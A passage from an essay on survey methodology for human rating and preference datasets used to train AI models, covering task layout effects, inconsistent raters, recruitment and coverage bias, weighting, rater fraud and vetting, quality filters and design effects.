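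In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues summarise, the single screen produced *more* offensive labels (40.0%) than separate screens did (35.4% and 33.8%). Asking about hate speech first rather than second raised its share by 7.3 points, compared with 1.4 points in the later experiment. Other differences between the two studies might explain the conflicting results, but a reader still can't correct for layout afterwards by assuming that a single screen always lowers the count.

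The order of the items also affects judgements. After a very hateful post, a milder one may seem harmless by comparison. In another experiment that Eckman and colleagues describe, raters flagged fewer tweets later in the sequence, though the design couldn't show whether contrast, fatigue or something else was responsible. Shuffling the items separately for each rater stops one sequence from influencing everyone in the same way, but it doesn't remove order effects.

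Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, measured these shifts in the 2022 ratings as design effects, a statistic pollsters use, and found values of 13 to 15 across the five layouts. They use the term more broadly than pollsters usually do, to include variance from the choice of layout. On that basis, a margin of error calculated from sampling alone would need to be 3.6 to 3.9 times as wide. Collecting more tweets under one layout would narrow the published margin without revealing the variance between layouts.

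They also gave the same tweets to seven AI models in 12 task designs. The design effects were 76.7 for offensive language and 110.6 for hate speech, but these include the choice of model, which has no counterpart in the human figures. In a closer comparison, the spread across designs was 1.4 times the human figure for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 points but raised the share that the models called offensive by almost 3 points, so a producer that has tested a layout on people still doesn't know how it will affect an AI judge.

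None of these experiments asked anyone to pick the better of two answers. Pairwise choices may be less vulnerable in one respect, because a layout that makes raters stricter should make them stricter about both answers. But raters could still habitually choose the first answer, or the layout could draw their attention to one quality, such as length, over another. Running the five-layout experiment on preference data would be useful.

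### Raters who have no preference

Many rating tasks force raters to choose between two answers. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A, 20% prefer B and 20% don't care. If those who don't care choose at random, the dataset records 70% for A. If they all choose the first answer and A comes first, it records 80%. With a "no preference" button, the dataset could have recorded the three groups separately.

Pollsters have argued for years about offering a "don't know" option, because respondents can also use it to avoid thinking. The little evidence on labelling is reassuring. Eckman and colleagues report an experiment that offered the option to half of the raters. Fewer than 3% used it, and the distribution of labels didn't change. In another study, raters marked themselves as uncertain more often on some types of text, and a model trained on the labels performed poorly on the same types. The option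 may be most useful for identifying difficult material.

It won't catch everyone, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. In work published in 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially random answers. Survey researchers call these *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that AI developers collect them too. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT.)

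Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for people who had judged the same thing, or nearly the same thing, more than once. In PRISM, people scored AI answers in conversation. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called two scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. By this measure, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are counted, and is 55% in an appendix that uses about 44,000 pairs. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two AI answers were not identical, so the rater may have had a good reason to score them differently.

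The clearest cases of inconsistent rating are 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, mostly because they couldn't imagine what preference the rater might have had. They classed another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, one person gave a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model scores of 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the next time. The researchers acknowledge that these classifications are their own interpretations. They also chose the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

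PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, but it has three pairs of prompts that make the same request in different words. In one pair, about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences cancelled out and the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. In another, which asked for dangerous instructions about a nuclear reactor, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. More raters would help with the variance in the first pair, but they wouldn't remove a 15-point difference that comes from wording.

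### Whether to remove inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined how raters' inconsistency affects a group's overall score. They measured each rater's consistency by comparing the spread of scores within a theme, such as self-harm, with the spread in random batches of that rater's scores. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points if both halves had supplied the same number of ratings, though the paper's abstract presents the full 13.2-point gap as the shift that filtering causes.

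The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, in which a prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they count 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent raters voted and 11 when only the less consistent ones did. Some flips are to be expected with any stricter or more lenient panel, because prompts scored near 50 will cross that line.

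The "inconsistent" raters may have been the more careful ones. On this measure, someone who scores every prompt about self-harm at 95 looks consistent, while someone who gives 20 to a worried parent's question and 95 to a request for methods looks inconsistent, even though a developer would want to keep that distinction. Part of the link between consistency and strictness might therefore come from how the researchers measured consistency.

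They accept the related objection that choosing A over B in 75% of settings is a weak preference, which a developer can reasonably train on. The reward-model formula represents it as a lead of about 1.1 for A. But they reply that the formula can't distinguish a weak preference from a reaction to irrelevant wording, and that the two need different treatment. They also reject inattention as a full explanation, because raters who had passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

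They did not test whether filtering produces a better reward model. Their evidence justifies measuring people's consistency, but not discarding people based on it. Age, education, politics and other traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency, so readers can't infer it from a table of demographics, and the producer has to measure and publish it.

### What a producer could publish

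Eckman and colleagues ask producers to release the exact wording of the task and the full instructions, including examples and test questions. AAPOR has similar rules on question wording and instructions. A producer could reasonably withhold test questions still in use if it disclosed that they exist. It should also date any changes to the task or instructions, since raters who started in March may have followed different rules from those who started in June.

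Publishing the instructions alone would not be enough. All five groups in the tweet experiment read the same definitions, so publishing only those would have left out the one thing that differed between the groups. Screenshots, which Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter call for, would show that difference, and also whether a definition was on the screen or behind a link.

A still image doesn't show how the order varied, so the producer would need to state whether software randomised which answer came first, and how it ordered the prompts and questions. It would be better if the released data recorded each answer's position, because any user could then check in a minute whether position affected the judgements. If the order is random and position has no effect, the first answer should win about half the time. In the example with two equal models, it would win 54% of the time, and over 10,000 judgements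 that gap is too large to put down to chance.

The disclosure should also include the response options, with any "no preference" or "both are bad" button, or a statement that there was none. If there was such a button, readers also need to know how many raters used it and what happened to those judgements.

Disclosing repeated items would be a new requirement, because AAPOR's list has nothing equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that raters don't just remember their answers. They estimate that 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. A producer would report the number of repeats, the gap between them and how often raters agreed with themselves, or say that it repeated nothing. OpenAI's 73% agreement between raters would look good if each rater matched their own earlier choices only 75% of the time,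 but if they matched them 95% of the time, most of the disagreement would be between people.

The suggested minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater suits contractors who judge thousands of items. It isn't feasible for a dataset such as *Community Alignment*, whose typical rater completed 26 conversations. Repeating 5% of those conversations would give about one repeat per rater, enough to estimate consistency across the whole dataset but not for any individual. Repeats also can't reveal a rater who misreads "helpful" the same way every time.

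## Recruiting raters and weighting their answers

Clear instructions and a well-designed interface don't help if the wrong people do the rating. A dataset producer has to decide whose judgements it wants, find a list of possible raters, and then invite, screen and pay them. Some raters drop out, and the producer may weight the answers of those who remain. Each step can introduce errors that often don't show in the finished data.

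### The population and the list

AAPOR requires researchers to state the criteria that define the population they study, such as age and location, and forbids them to generalize beyond what the sampling frame justifies. AI researchers can be vaguer about whom their raters represent. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared models' advice on everyday dilemmas with the choices of 550 raters, whom they treat as a proxy for the general population. Most of the raters came from the United States and Britain, so "general population" could mean the people of those two countries or people everywhere.

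Any list of possible raters leaves some of the population out. The resulting error, called coverage bias, follows a simple formula:

bias = share left out × (result among those covered − result among those left out)

Suppose a producer wants to describe all the adults in a country, but 40% of them could never have appeared in its pool. If 60% of the people in the pool and 45% of the rest choose answer A, the true figure is 54%. The pool's figure is therefore too high by 0.4 × (60 − 45), or 6 points. Collecting more judgements from the same pool wouldn't remove this bias, just as it wouldn't remove the bias from raters' habit of picking the first answer.

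The producer would see only the 60%. If it disclosed that its pool excluded 40% of the population, a reader could work out that the true figure lies between 36% (if everyone outside the pool prefers B) and 76% (if they all prefer A). Narrowing that range requires evidence about people outside the pool, such as answers from a small sample recruited by post.

Poor coverage causes no bias where the people left out would answer the same way as those included. American and English raters in the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues chose the more empathetic action equally often, 42% of the time, and most other groups differed by only a few points. If the people left out differed by 2 points from those included, leaving out 40% of the population would cause a bias of 0.8 points. But these are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, so opposite differences on individual dilemmas could cancel out. The researchers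 could also compare only groups already in the pool.

The earlier PRISM dataset is a good model of how to describe a sampling frame. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 AI models, and links each person's scores to a detailed profile. The researchers recruited everyone through Prolific, where people sign up for paid studies. To be eligible, people had to speak fluent English and live in the country where they were born. The researchers published the number of eligible people in each country. More than two-thirds were American or British, so the researchers ran 33 separate recruitment studies and set quotas to stop a few countries from dominating.

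| Country | Share of eligible Prolific pool | Share of PRISM participants |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain | 69.5% | 48.5% |
| South Africa | 6.5% | 5.9% |
| Portugal | 3.3% | 0.5% |
| Mexico | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| New Zealand | 0.4% | 5.1% |
| Israel | 0.3% | 4.1% |

Quotas could bring in more New Zealanders, but not Nigerians, because all of the pool's eligible African members lived in South Africa. One small Mistral model ranked seven places higher among African participants than overall. That result mainly describes English-speaking South Africans on one website, but without the figures for the pool, a reader might apply it to the whole continent.

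### Invitations and eligibility screens

Researchers on Prolific often accept eligible people until the places run out, which favours whoever is online when a study opens. Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026, *Hybrid Panels*) tried to limit this effect in a survey of Prolific users in Germany by opening 300 places at each of four times, including a weekend and a public holiday. AAPOR asks only for the dates of data collection, but opening times would also be useful for a crowd platform.

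Some producers recruit raters from several sources. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of people's preferences for AI agents, first recruited through the researchers' own contacts and turned to Prolific when too few people responded. Researchers' acquaintances probably know more about AI than most people do. AAPOR requires surveys to report how many responses came from each source, which would let a reader judge how much this difference matters.

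*The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) limited eligibility to people who had submitted work to at least 100 earlier studies, had an approval rate of 95% or more, and used an AI assistant at least once a month. Each rule is reasonable, but together they select experienced platform workers who already use AI. That selection suits a dataset about regular users but would be a serious flaw in one about everyone an AI system affects.

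A table of demographics won't necessarily reveal that a sample has too few inexperienced raters. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared its 2,500 participants with Prolific's active users in the United States, Britain and Canada. Most demographic differences were modest, but people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented in all three countries. Approval filters may matter more for opinions than for facts. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected ratings of AI answers from 1,095 people with approval rates above 95%. If earlier researchers tended to reject unusual answers, such a filter could remove some of the diversity that a study of differing values needs.

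Producers can easily publish how many people a screening question removed. *I wanted it to feel more personal* (2026), a study of people who customise AI companions, reports that 1,071 people entered and 858 failed the screening question. The researchers then removed another 44, who had misunderstood the topic or appeared to have used AI to answer, and analysed the remaining 169. Heavy losses are normal in studies of an uncommon habit, but they would be a warning sign in a dataset meant to reflect ordinary users.

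Screens can also admit people they were meant to exclude. PRISM relied on the country details in people's Prolific profiles, but when Kirk and colleagues asked participants directly, 179 of them (12%) said they were born in one country and lived in another. The researchers kept these participants in the dataset and disclosed that they had done so.

### Quotas, pay and dropout

Quotas can make a sample look more balanced than it is. For PRISM's American and British samples, Prolific matched participants to the census on age, ethnicity and gender separately, not in combination. If a place takes too long to fill, as can happen with people over 65, Prolific gives it to someone from a different group. When Kirk and colleagues later tried to rebalance the sample, they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to draw on. A producer that used quotas should publish the targets and the numbers it reached,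 including for combinations of traits where this wouldn't identify anyone.

Pay affects who accepts the work and how long they spend on it. AAPOR asks for details of the pay and how it was delivered, such as by cash or gift card. An hourly rate is the most useful figure, and readers can calculate one from a flat fee if the producer also gives the typical time taken. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* reports a payment of $4 for a study that took a median of 25 minutes, or about $9.50 an hour. Taubenfeld and colleagues say only that pay was fair and in line with market rates, so readers can't calculate an hourly rate.

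Dropout causes bias in the same way as poor coverage. The bias equals the share of raters who leave times the difference between their ratings and those of the raters who stay. Dropout may be a bigger problem among contractors who rate answers for months than among people who fill in a ten-minute survey, because contractors who dislike the work or disagree with the guidelines have more time to quit. A producer could report how many raters started, how many left and at what stage.

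Interruptions can make a sample larger than planned. Cyberattacks disrupted PRISM's website, and some participants who lost their places came back to finish after others had replaced them. The two census-based samples, planned at 300 people each, ended up with 727 in total. The paper reports 386 for one country and 341 for the other, but its text and one of its tables differ on which country had which number.

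### A completed form from a crowd platform

AAPOR's disclosure items were designed for pollsters, but they can also be used for studies that recruit on crowd platforms. Romberg and colleagues report each item in an appendix, from the sponsor and population to weighting (there was none) and limitations. Their study was a survey, not a rating task, but they recruited in much the same way as many AI researchers do.

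Of the 6,032 eligible people invited, 1,260 started the survey and 1,201 completed it. The participation rate, completions divided by invitations, was 19.9%. Among those who started, 45 left early and 14 ran out of time, so 95% finished.

The survey closed when its 1,200 places were full, so the other 80% did not all refuse. Some may never have seen the invitation, and others may have arrived too late. With twice as many places, the participation rate might have been much higher. To interpret a participation rate, readers need to know when and why recruitment stopped.

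The participation rate among Prolific volunteers is not comparable to the response rate of a conventional poll, because the volunteers had already selected themselves once, when they joined Prolific. NORC's *Response Rate Calculation Methodology* (2016) explains that the standard response metrics suit panels recruited by probability sampling and don't carry over to volunteer panels. SSRS's *AAPOR Task Force Report on Data Quality Metrics for Online Samples* aims, among other things, to find alternatives to completion and response rates.

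The completed form also has some mistakes. Its entry on screening is "no screening was conducted", but another entry lists a 95% acceptance rate on earlier tasks for all participants. The form mentions an incentive, but the amount, the German minimum wage of €13.90 an hour, appears only in the main text. The end dates for data collection in the form and the main text differ by a day. A reviewer could have caught these problems in a few minutes, as AAPOR's reviewers do for members of its Transparency Initiative.

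The survey also shows why it matters who declines. Romberg and colleagues asked people whether they would join a panel in which AI helped with their answers or responded for them. Those who said they probably would had more favourable attitudes to AI than those who wouldn't (an average of 3.63 against 3.13 on the researchers' scale). They were also more often men and leaned further to the right, though their education was similar. These are stated intentions about an unusual kind of panel, but a project to rate AI answers could easily attract AI enthusiasts in the same way. A producer could check by asking its raters a question about AI from a national survey and comparing the results.

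### Weighting raters to a population

Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by giving people from underrepresented groups more weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the raters

If people over 55 make up 40% of the population but 10% of the raters, each rater over 55 gets a weight of 4 and every other rater gets 0.67. The weighted result depends heavily on a few raters, which raises the design effect to about 2, so 1,000 raters give roughly the precision of 500. A producer that publishes weighted results should therefore publish the size of each group before weighting.

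Kirk and colleagues instead removed people to bring their samples closer to the census, cutting the usable British sample from 283 to 243 and the American one from 297 to 230. Some groups were still off by around 7 percentage points, with too few older people in the British sample and too many white people in the American one. They point out that a smaller sample may also be less representative on traits they didn't measure.

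Petrova and colleagues used both quotas and weights in HUMAINE, their ranking of 28 models. They recruited from 22 overlapping groups in the United States and Britain: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three American and five British political groups. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each group's preferences differed from the average, and weighted those differences by the group's share of the population.

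Age made the most difference. Older British participants, for example, ranked the Mistral model much lower than younger ones did, while the overall winner, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better among older people. People aged 55 and over also called more ties (12.5% of comparisons, against 9.7% among those under 35). A sample with too few older people could therefore change the ranking and make the public look slightly more decisive than it is.

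The statistical model adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it would miss a preference found only among, for example, older Black voters. Petrova and colleagues say they weighted to census data, but neither country's census asks about political affiliation, so the political shares must have come from somewhere else. Naming the source of the weighting figures, as AAPOR requires, would show where.

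Participants could also take part once for each group they belonged to. The 119,890 published judgements, at five per comparison, make 23,978 comparisons from 23,404 participants. Either few people took part more than once, or the participant count includes some people more than once. Reporting the number of distinct people would resolve this.

Developers can weight training data too. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, propose copying the judgements of underrepresented raters until the dataset matches the population. They tested this in a simulation based on the tweets from the layout experiment by Kern and colleagues. Half of the simulated population was quick to take offence and half was slow, but two-thirds of the raters were slow. Dividing each group's share of the population by its share of the raters gives weights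 of 0.75 for the slow raters and 1.5 for the quick ones. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so each judgement from a quick rater is added to the dataset a second time.

Models trained on the unbalanced data were worse at predicting what share of people would find a tweet offensive, and the error grew with the gap between the two types of rater. Copying brought their performance on this task close to that of models trained on balanced data. But the models' F1 scores, a common measure of accuracy on yes-or-no labels, hardly differed across the training datasets, so a developer who looked only at F1 could easily conclude that the choice of raters didn't matter. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying did not help overall, though it seemed to help with the tweets that divided people most.

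This was a favourable test because rater type explained all the differences the researchers had built in. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that a real producer would have to find out which traits affect judgements, get truthful answers from raters and find reliable population figures for the same traits. They tested yes-or-no labels, so the effect on a reward model trained on pairs of answers is unknown.

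Copying judgements also adds no new opinions. In the simulation, copying turned three quick raters' judgements of each tweet into six, for a total of 12, but by a standard approximation those 12 are about as precise as eight independent judgements. Weighting also can't represent a group that has no raters. Giving more weight to the few people over 65 on a crowd platform assumes that they resemble people over 65 who would never join one, and that assumption can't be tested using the weights.

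Even perfect weights would not settle whether a model should learn the average preference. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting groups of 100 Americans choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were white, the average rating across the population tended to be higher than when the group was representative, but non-white people did worse. In their American sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of winning when a participant saw it alongside three others. Releasing judgements by group, where privacy allows, would let users of a dataset decide for themselves whether to use the average.

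### Raters who aren't meant to represent the public

AI developers can fairly reply that they often don't want the public's opinion. They may want engineers to judge code, or raters who will follow a safety policy. Survey researchers accept this kind of argument. AAPOR's *Reassessing Survey Methods* (2023) uses "fitness for use" to mean that the amount of error people can tolerate depends on why they need the data.

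When raters are chosen for their expertise, census quotas and population weights are irrelevant, but most of the other disclosure items still apply. AAPOR's examples of a population include people who work in a particular sector. A dataset of doctors' judgements should say which specialities and countries the doctors came from, where the producer found them, who checked their qualifications, what they were paid and how many dropped out. Hospital surgeons and family doctors might well disagree about the best answer to a question on back pain.

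*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) is a good example of disclosure for skilled raters. The study used 424 "fact checkers" from a group that Prolific had already approved for AI work, with approval rates of at least 80% and pay of £15 an hour. The researchers excluded people in Italy and Germany because some links didn't work there, and let participants consult AI tools but not rely on them exclusively. These raters don't need to represent the public, but the study uses their answers as a human baseline, and readers who didn't know how they were selected might think the average person would do as well.

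Raters who apply a policy are more like survey coders than respondents, so AAPOR's rules on reporting the number of coders, their training and their level of agreement suit them. The values in the data are supposed to come from the policy, so the producer should also publish it and say who wrote it. If the producer then advertises that "people prefer" its model, it is making a claim about a population, and readers again need to know how the raters were recruited.

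A producer can also have different groups of raters judge the same items to test whether they set their own views aside. If older and younger raters still disagree after training, the policy has left room for personal opinion, and readers need to know who the raters were.

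## Checking raters and limiting how much each one does

A producer can describe its raters accurately only if they are who they claim to be. For about a decade, two American survey firms, Op4G and Slice, sold clients answers from people they called "ants", who posed as genuine respondents for a small fee. According to the press release *Third Man Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Hampshire, 2026), the organisers helped the ants avoid detection by telling them how to answer screening questions and how long to stay on a survey, and by encouraging them to hide their locations with a virtual private network (VPN). In later years, false data brought in about 90% of the firms' revenue.

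The firms mixed real and invented answers, so clients couldn't tell which were which. According to Retraction Watch's *Decade-long fraud by market survey firm a 'gut punch' for researchers* (2026), the psychologist David Victorson threw out an entire survey and repeated it, and his main findings held. Another team asked a journal to retract its study of young adults with cancer, although the team couldn't establish that any of the data was false.

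Producers of AI data can check their raters in similar ways, but each check can admit unsuitable raters and exclude suitable ones.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Whom it may wrongly remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity document and face scan | Invented people | Account holders who let someone else do the work | People without current papers |
| Location | Ordinary VPNs | Traffic routed through a home in the right country | Travellers; people who use a VPN for privacy |
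| Language test | Raters who can't follow the text | Raters who get help with the test | Fluent speakers of another dialect |
| Proof of credentials | False claims to a degree | Experts working outside their speciality | Skilled people without the formal qualification |
| Search for duplicate accounts | One person with several accounts | Several people behind one account | Relatives who share a computer |
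| Qualification test | Raters who don't understand the task at the start | Raters who become careless later | People who reasonably disagree with the answer key |
| Attention check | Raters who aren't reading | Lapses between checks | Careful raters who slip |
| Speed limit | Answers given faster than anyone could read | Raters who leave the page open | Fast readers |
| Agreement with other raters | Erratic raters | Raters who always give the most popular answer | Raters with minority views |

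### Identity, location and skill

For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters joined online groups that trade in rater accounts, mostly for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to open a Spanish account using one reporter's identity papers. Because platforms can recognise most VPNs, he planned to connect through a residential proxy, which makes traffic appear to come from an ordinary home. A second man, in Kenya, said he worked on a Canadian's account and kept half the pay.

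These were mostly the traders' own claims. The reporters stopped before opening the Spanish account, and when they tried to buy an account, they paid $100 and got nothing. So the investigation doesn't show how many judgements come from traded accounts. Outlier told the reporters that every contributor must verify their identity and that it investigates suspicious accounts. It evidently catches some, since one organiser complained that it had blocked 40 of his.

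If a Kenyan rater uses a Canadian account, the dataset will record a Kenyan's judgement as a Canadian's. This may do little harm if the task is a maths problem and the rater is good at maths. On a question about religion or family, it would distort any comparison between countries, and weighting the data by country would make the error worse.

Scale AI sometimes used crude methods to keep out cheats. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an Inc. magazine investigation of the company's work for Google in 2023 and 2024. Internal guidelines called for refusing or removing contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. That would exclude honest people along with the spammers, and a reader who didn't know about the ban might assume that contributors from those countries were missing by chance. A former manager also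 told Inc. that clients asked for raters with particular degrees but nobody verified the degrees. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it removed spam before delivering anything to customers.

Some vendors run more checks on raters. 科技迷M (2026), in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), follows a writer hired by Mercor, a company that supplies expert raters. An AI interviewed her, and she then had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. Her second project was to judge conversations between a chatbot and people who seemed to be practising their English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Training began 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract. A background check confirming that someone is a writer doesn't show that she can judge what helps a Vietnamese student.

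Raters may often be poorly prepared for their tasks. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 87% of 160 American data workers said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey and recruited through social media and workers' networks, so it may overrepresent unhappy workers. Still, a producer that reports its raters' degrees should also report what training they had for the task.

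Stricter checks also intrude on raters' privacy. In October 2026, the European privacy group noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, lists allegations that workers had to send identity documents and video of their faces to a verification firm, and that as many as 19 trackers recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements while they worked. Scale AI rejected the allegations and said that it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them, according to Popular AI's *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (2026). As of early November, regulators had not established any wrongdoing.

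A disclosure standard shouldn't lead producers to collect more personal data than they need. It could have them report which checks they used, who ran them, and whether they checked raters once at sign-up or throughout the project. Timing matters because a check at sign-up can't catch someone who rents out an account a month later. Producers could withhold details that would help people cheat, such as how they detect proxies.

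### Tests and time limits

A qualification test compares a candidate's answers with a key. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors partly by how closely they agreed with its researchers on sample tasks. This makes sense if the aim is to apply the researchers' standards, but it also selects people who share their tastes. A dataset producer that uses such a test should disclose who wrote the key, the pass mark and how many people failed.

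Attention checks are questions with an obvious answer, such as an instruction to choose the second option. Suppose a dataset producer uses ten checks, and a careful rater gets each one right 95% of the time. If the producer requires a perfect score, it will reject 40% of careful raters. If it allows up to two mistakes, it will reject only about 1%, but someone who clicks at random will pass about 5% of the time if each check has two options. Readers can therefore learn very little from the statement "we used attention checks" without the number of checks and the pass mark.

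Raters who pass attention checks can still become less accurate. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined records from 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 images, with ten attention checks mixed in. One worker passed the checks and was almost perfect for most of the session, but got worse in the second half before partly recovering. The researchers picked this worker because of that pattern, so the case doesn't show how common such lapses are.

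Requiring a minimum time per item has a similar weakness. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) describes three students who labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to less than nine. But they spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about, so a minimum time would not have isolated the doubtful labels.

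Vendors sometimes cause raters to rush. In the American survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. Producers should therefore publish any target or maximum time as well as the minimum.

In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who use crowd workers. They report that they excluded anyone who finished in under two minutes, when the median time was 13.8 minutes. A reader can work out from their totals that this rule removed six people. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI-written answers, 17 had blocked the workers responsible, but Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues warn that the signals researchers rely on are often unreliable.

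### Filtering by agreement

Checking whether a rater agrees with the others requires no extra questions, but excluding raters who disagree can remove the views that the dataset is supposed to record.

Suppose 100 raters choose between secular and religious replies to grieving users. Seventy-five always choose the secular reply, 20 always choose the religious one, and five click at random. A secular rater will agree with the other 99 about 77% of the time, a religious rater about 22% of the time, and a random clicker half the time. If the producer removes the 20 raters with the lowest agreement, it will lose every religious rater and keep all five random clickers. The dataset will then have a high agreement score, but the share of choices for the secular reply will have risen from 77.5% to about 97%.

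Real disagreements are rarely this clear-cut, but *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in two real datasets. In one, 123 people had judged the safety of AI conversations, and the researchers who collected the data had classed 19 of them (15%) as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 crowd workers about their experiences, of whom 40 (19%) were classed as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues tested whether three common filters would find these people in each dataset.

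The filters did badly. In the survey of crowd workers, removing nobody was the right decision for 81% of the people, and no filter did better at any setting. In the safety dataset, two of the three filters did slightly better than removing nobody, as long as they removed fewer than 10% of raters. The best results came from removing only the worst 2% to 4%. Removing more than about 5% moved the average ratings further from those of the genuine raters.

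The filters failed partly because they rely on spammers answering erratically. Most of the spammers had answer patterns much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who always picks the most common answer will agree with other raters fairly often. The "spammer" labels came from earlier quality checks, which may have mislabeled some people, so the exact scores are less reliable than the general pattern.

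*The Consensus Trap* (2026) goes further and argues that high agreement requires removing the people or labels that differ. That claim is too strong for checkable tasks, where raters can agree because they are all correct, but it fairly describes NVIDIA's decision to keep only the three most similar ratings for each pair of answers.

Other statistical methods are meant to separate a minority view from noise. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents one that allows different groups of raters to have different correct answers. In simulations, the method recovered the minority's answers with little loss of accuracy for the majority, while standard methods did worse on the minority as the groups' views diverged. But it needs enough minority raters on each item, because if only one religious rater sees a pair of replies, no formula can distinguish disagreement from a misclick.

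Producers also sometimes ban workers by mistake. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI left internal files open to anyone with the link, and that some of them labelled workers as "cheating" or "mistakenly banned".

AAPOR requires researchers to describe their quality checks and discuss any exclusions. It mentions attention checks, time limits, identical answers to every question, and steps to stop people from taking part twice. It doesn't explicitly require a count of exclusions under each rule, though AI data would benefit from one. For every rule, a producer could publish the threshold, the number of raters and judgements removed, and the main result before and after. In the example of the grieving users, a reader would immediately notice the jump from 77.5% to 97%. The producer should also say whether it chose the rules before or after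 seeing the results.

Better still, the producer could keep the removed judgements in the dataset and mark them as excluded, so that others can check whether the filter removed spammers or dissenters. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study but could use only two, mainly because the producers of the others had not kept or released the spammers' answers.

### How much the busiest raters count

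A dataset with 10,000 judgements contains less information than it seems to if a few people made most of them. A rater who likes long answers will probably like them in the next comparison too. The design effect measures this loss. For equal workloads, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here, *m* is the number of judgements per rater. ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, which measures how much more alike two judgements by the same rater are than two by different raters. It is 0 when they are no more alike and 1 when each rater gives the same result every time. Dividing the total number of judgements by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent judgements would give an equally precise estimate.

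Suppose ρ is 0.05, meaning that raters' habits have only a slight influence. If 200 raters make 50 judgements each, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, and the 10,000 judgements are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones. If 20 raters make 500 each, the design effect is 25.95, and the 10,000 judgements are equivalent to only about 385.

Workloads are rarely equal. When they differ, a standard approximation replaces *m* with a larger figure, the sum of the raters' squared workloads divided by the total number of judgements. Suppose 20 of the 200 raters do 80% of the work, as in Anthropic's early dataset. Those 20 make 400 judgements each, and the other 180 make about 11 each. The average is still 50, but *m* is replaced by 322, and the design effect rises to about 17.

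| Who made the 10,000 judgements | Design effect | Effective judgements | Margin of error on a 50% result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 raters, one each | 1 | 10,000 | 1.0 point |
| 200 raters, 50 each | 3.45 | 2,900 | 1.8 points |
| 200 raters, of whom 20 do 80% | 17.1 | 590 | 4.0 points |
| 20 raters, 500 each | 25.95 | 385 | 5.0 points |

If a producer published only the number of raters and judgements, the second and third rows would look identical. The margins describe only how far the result might change with other raters recruited the same way, so they don't cover the bias from using volunteers.

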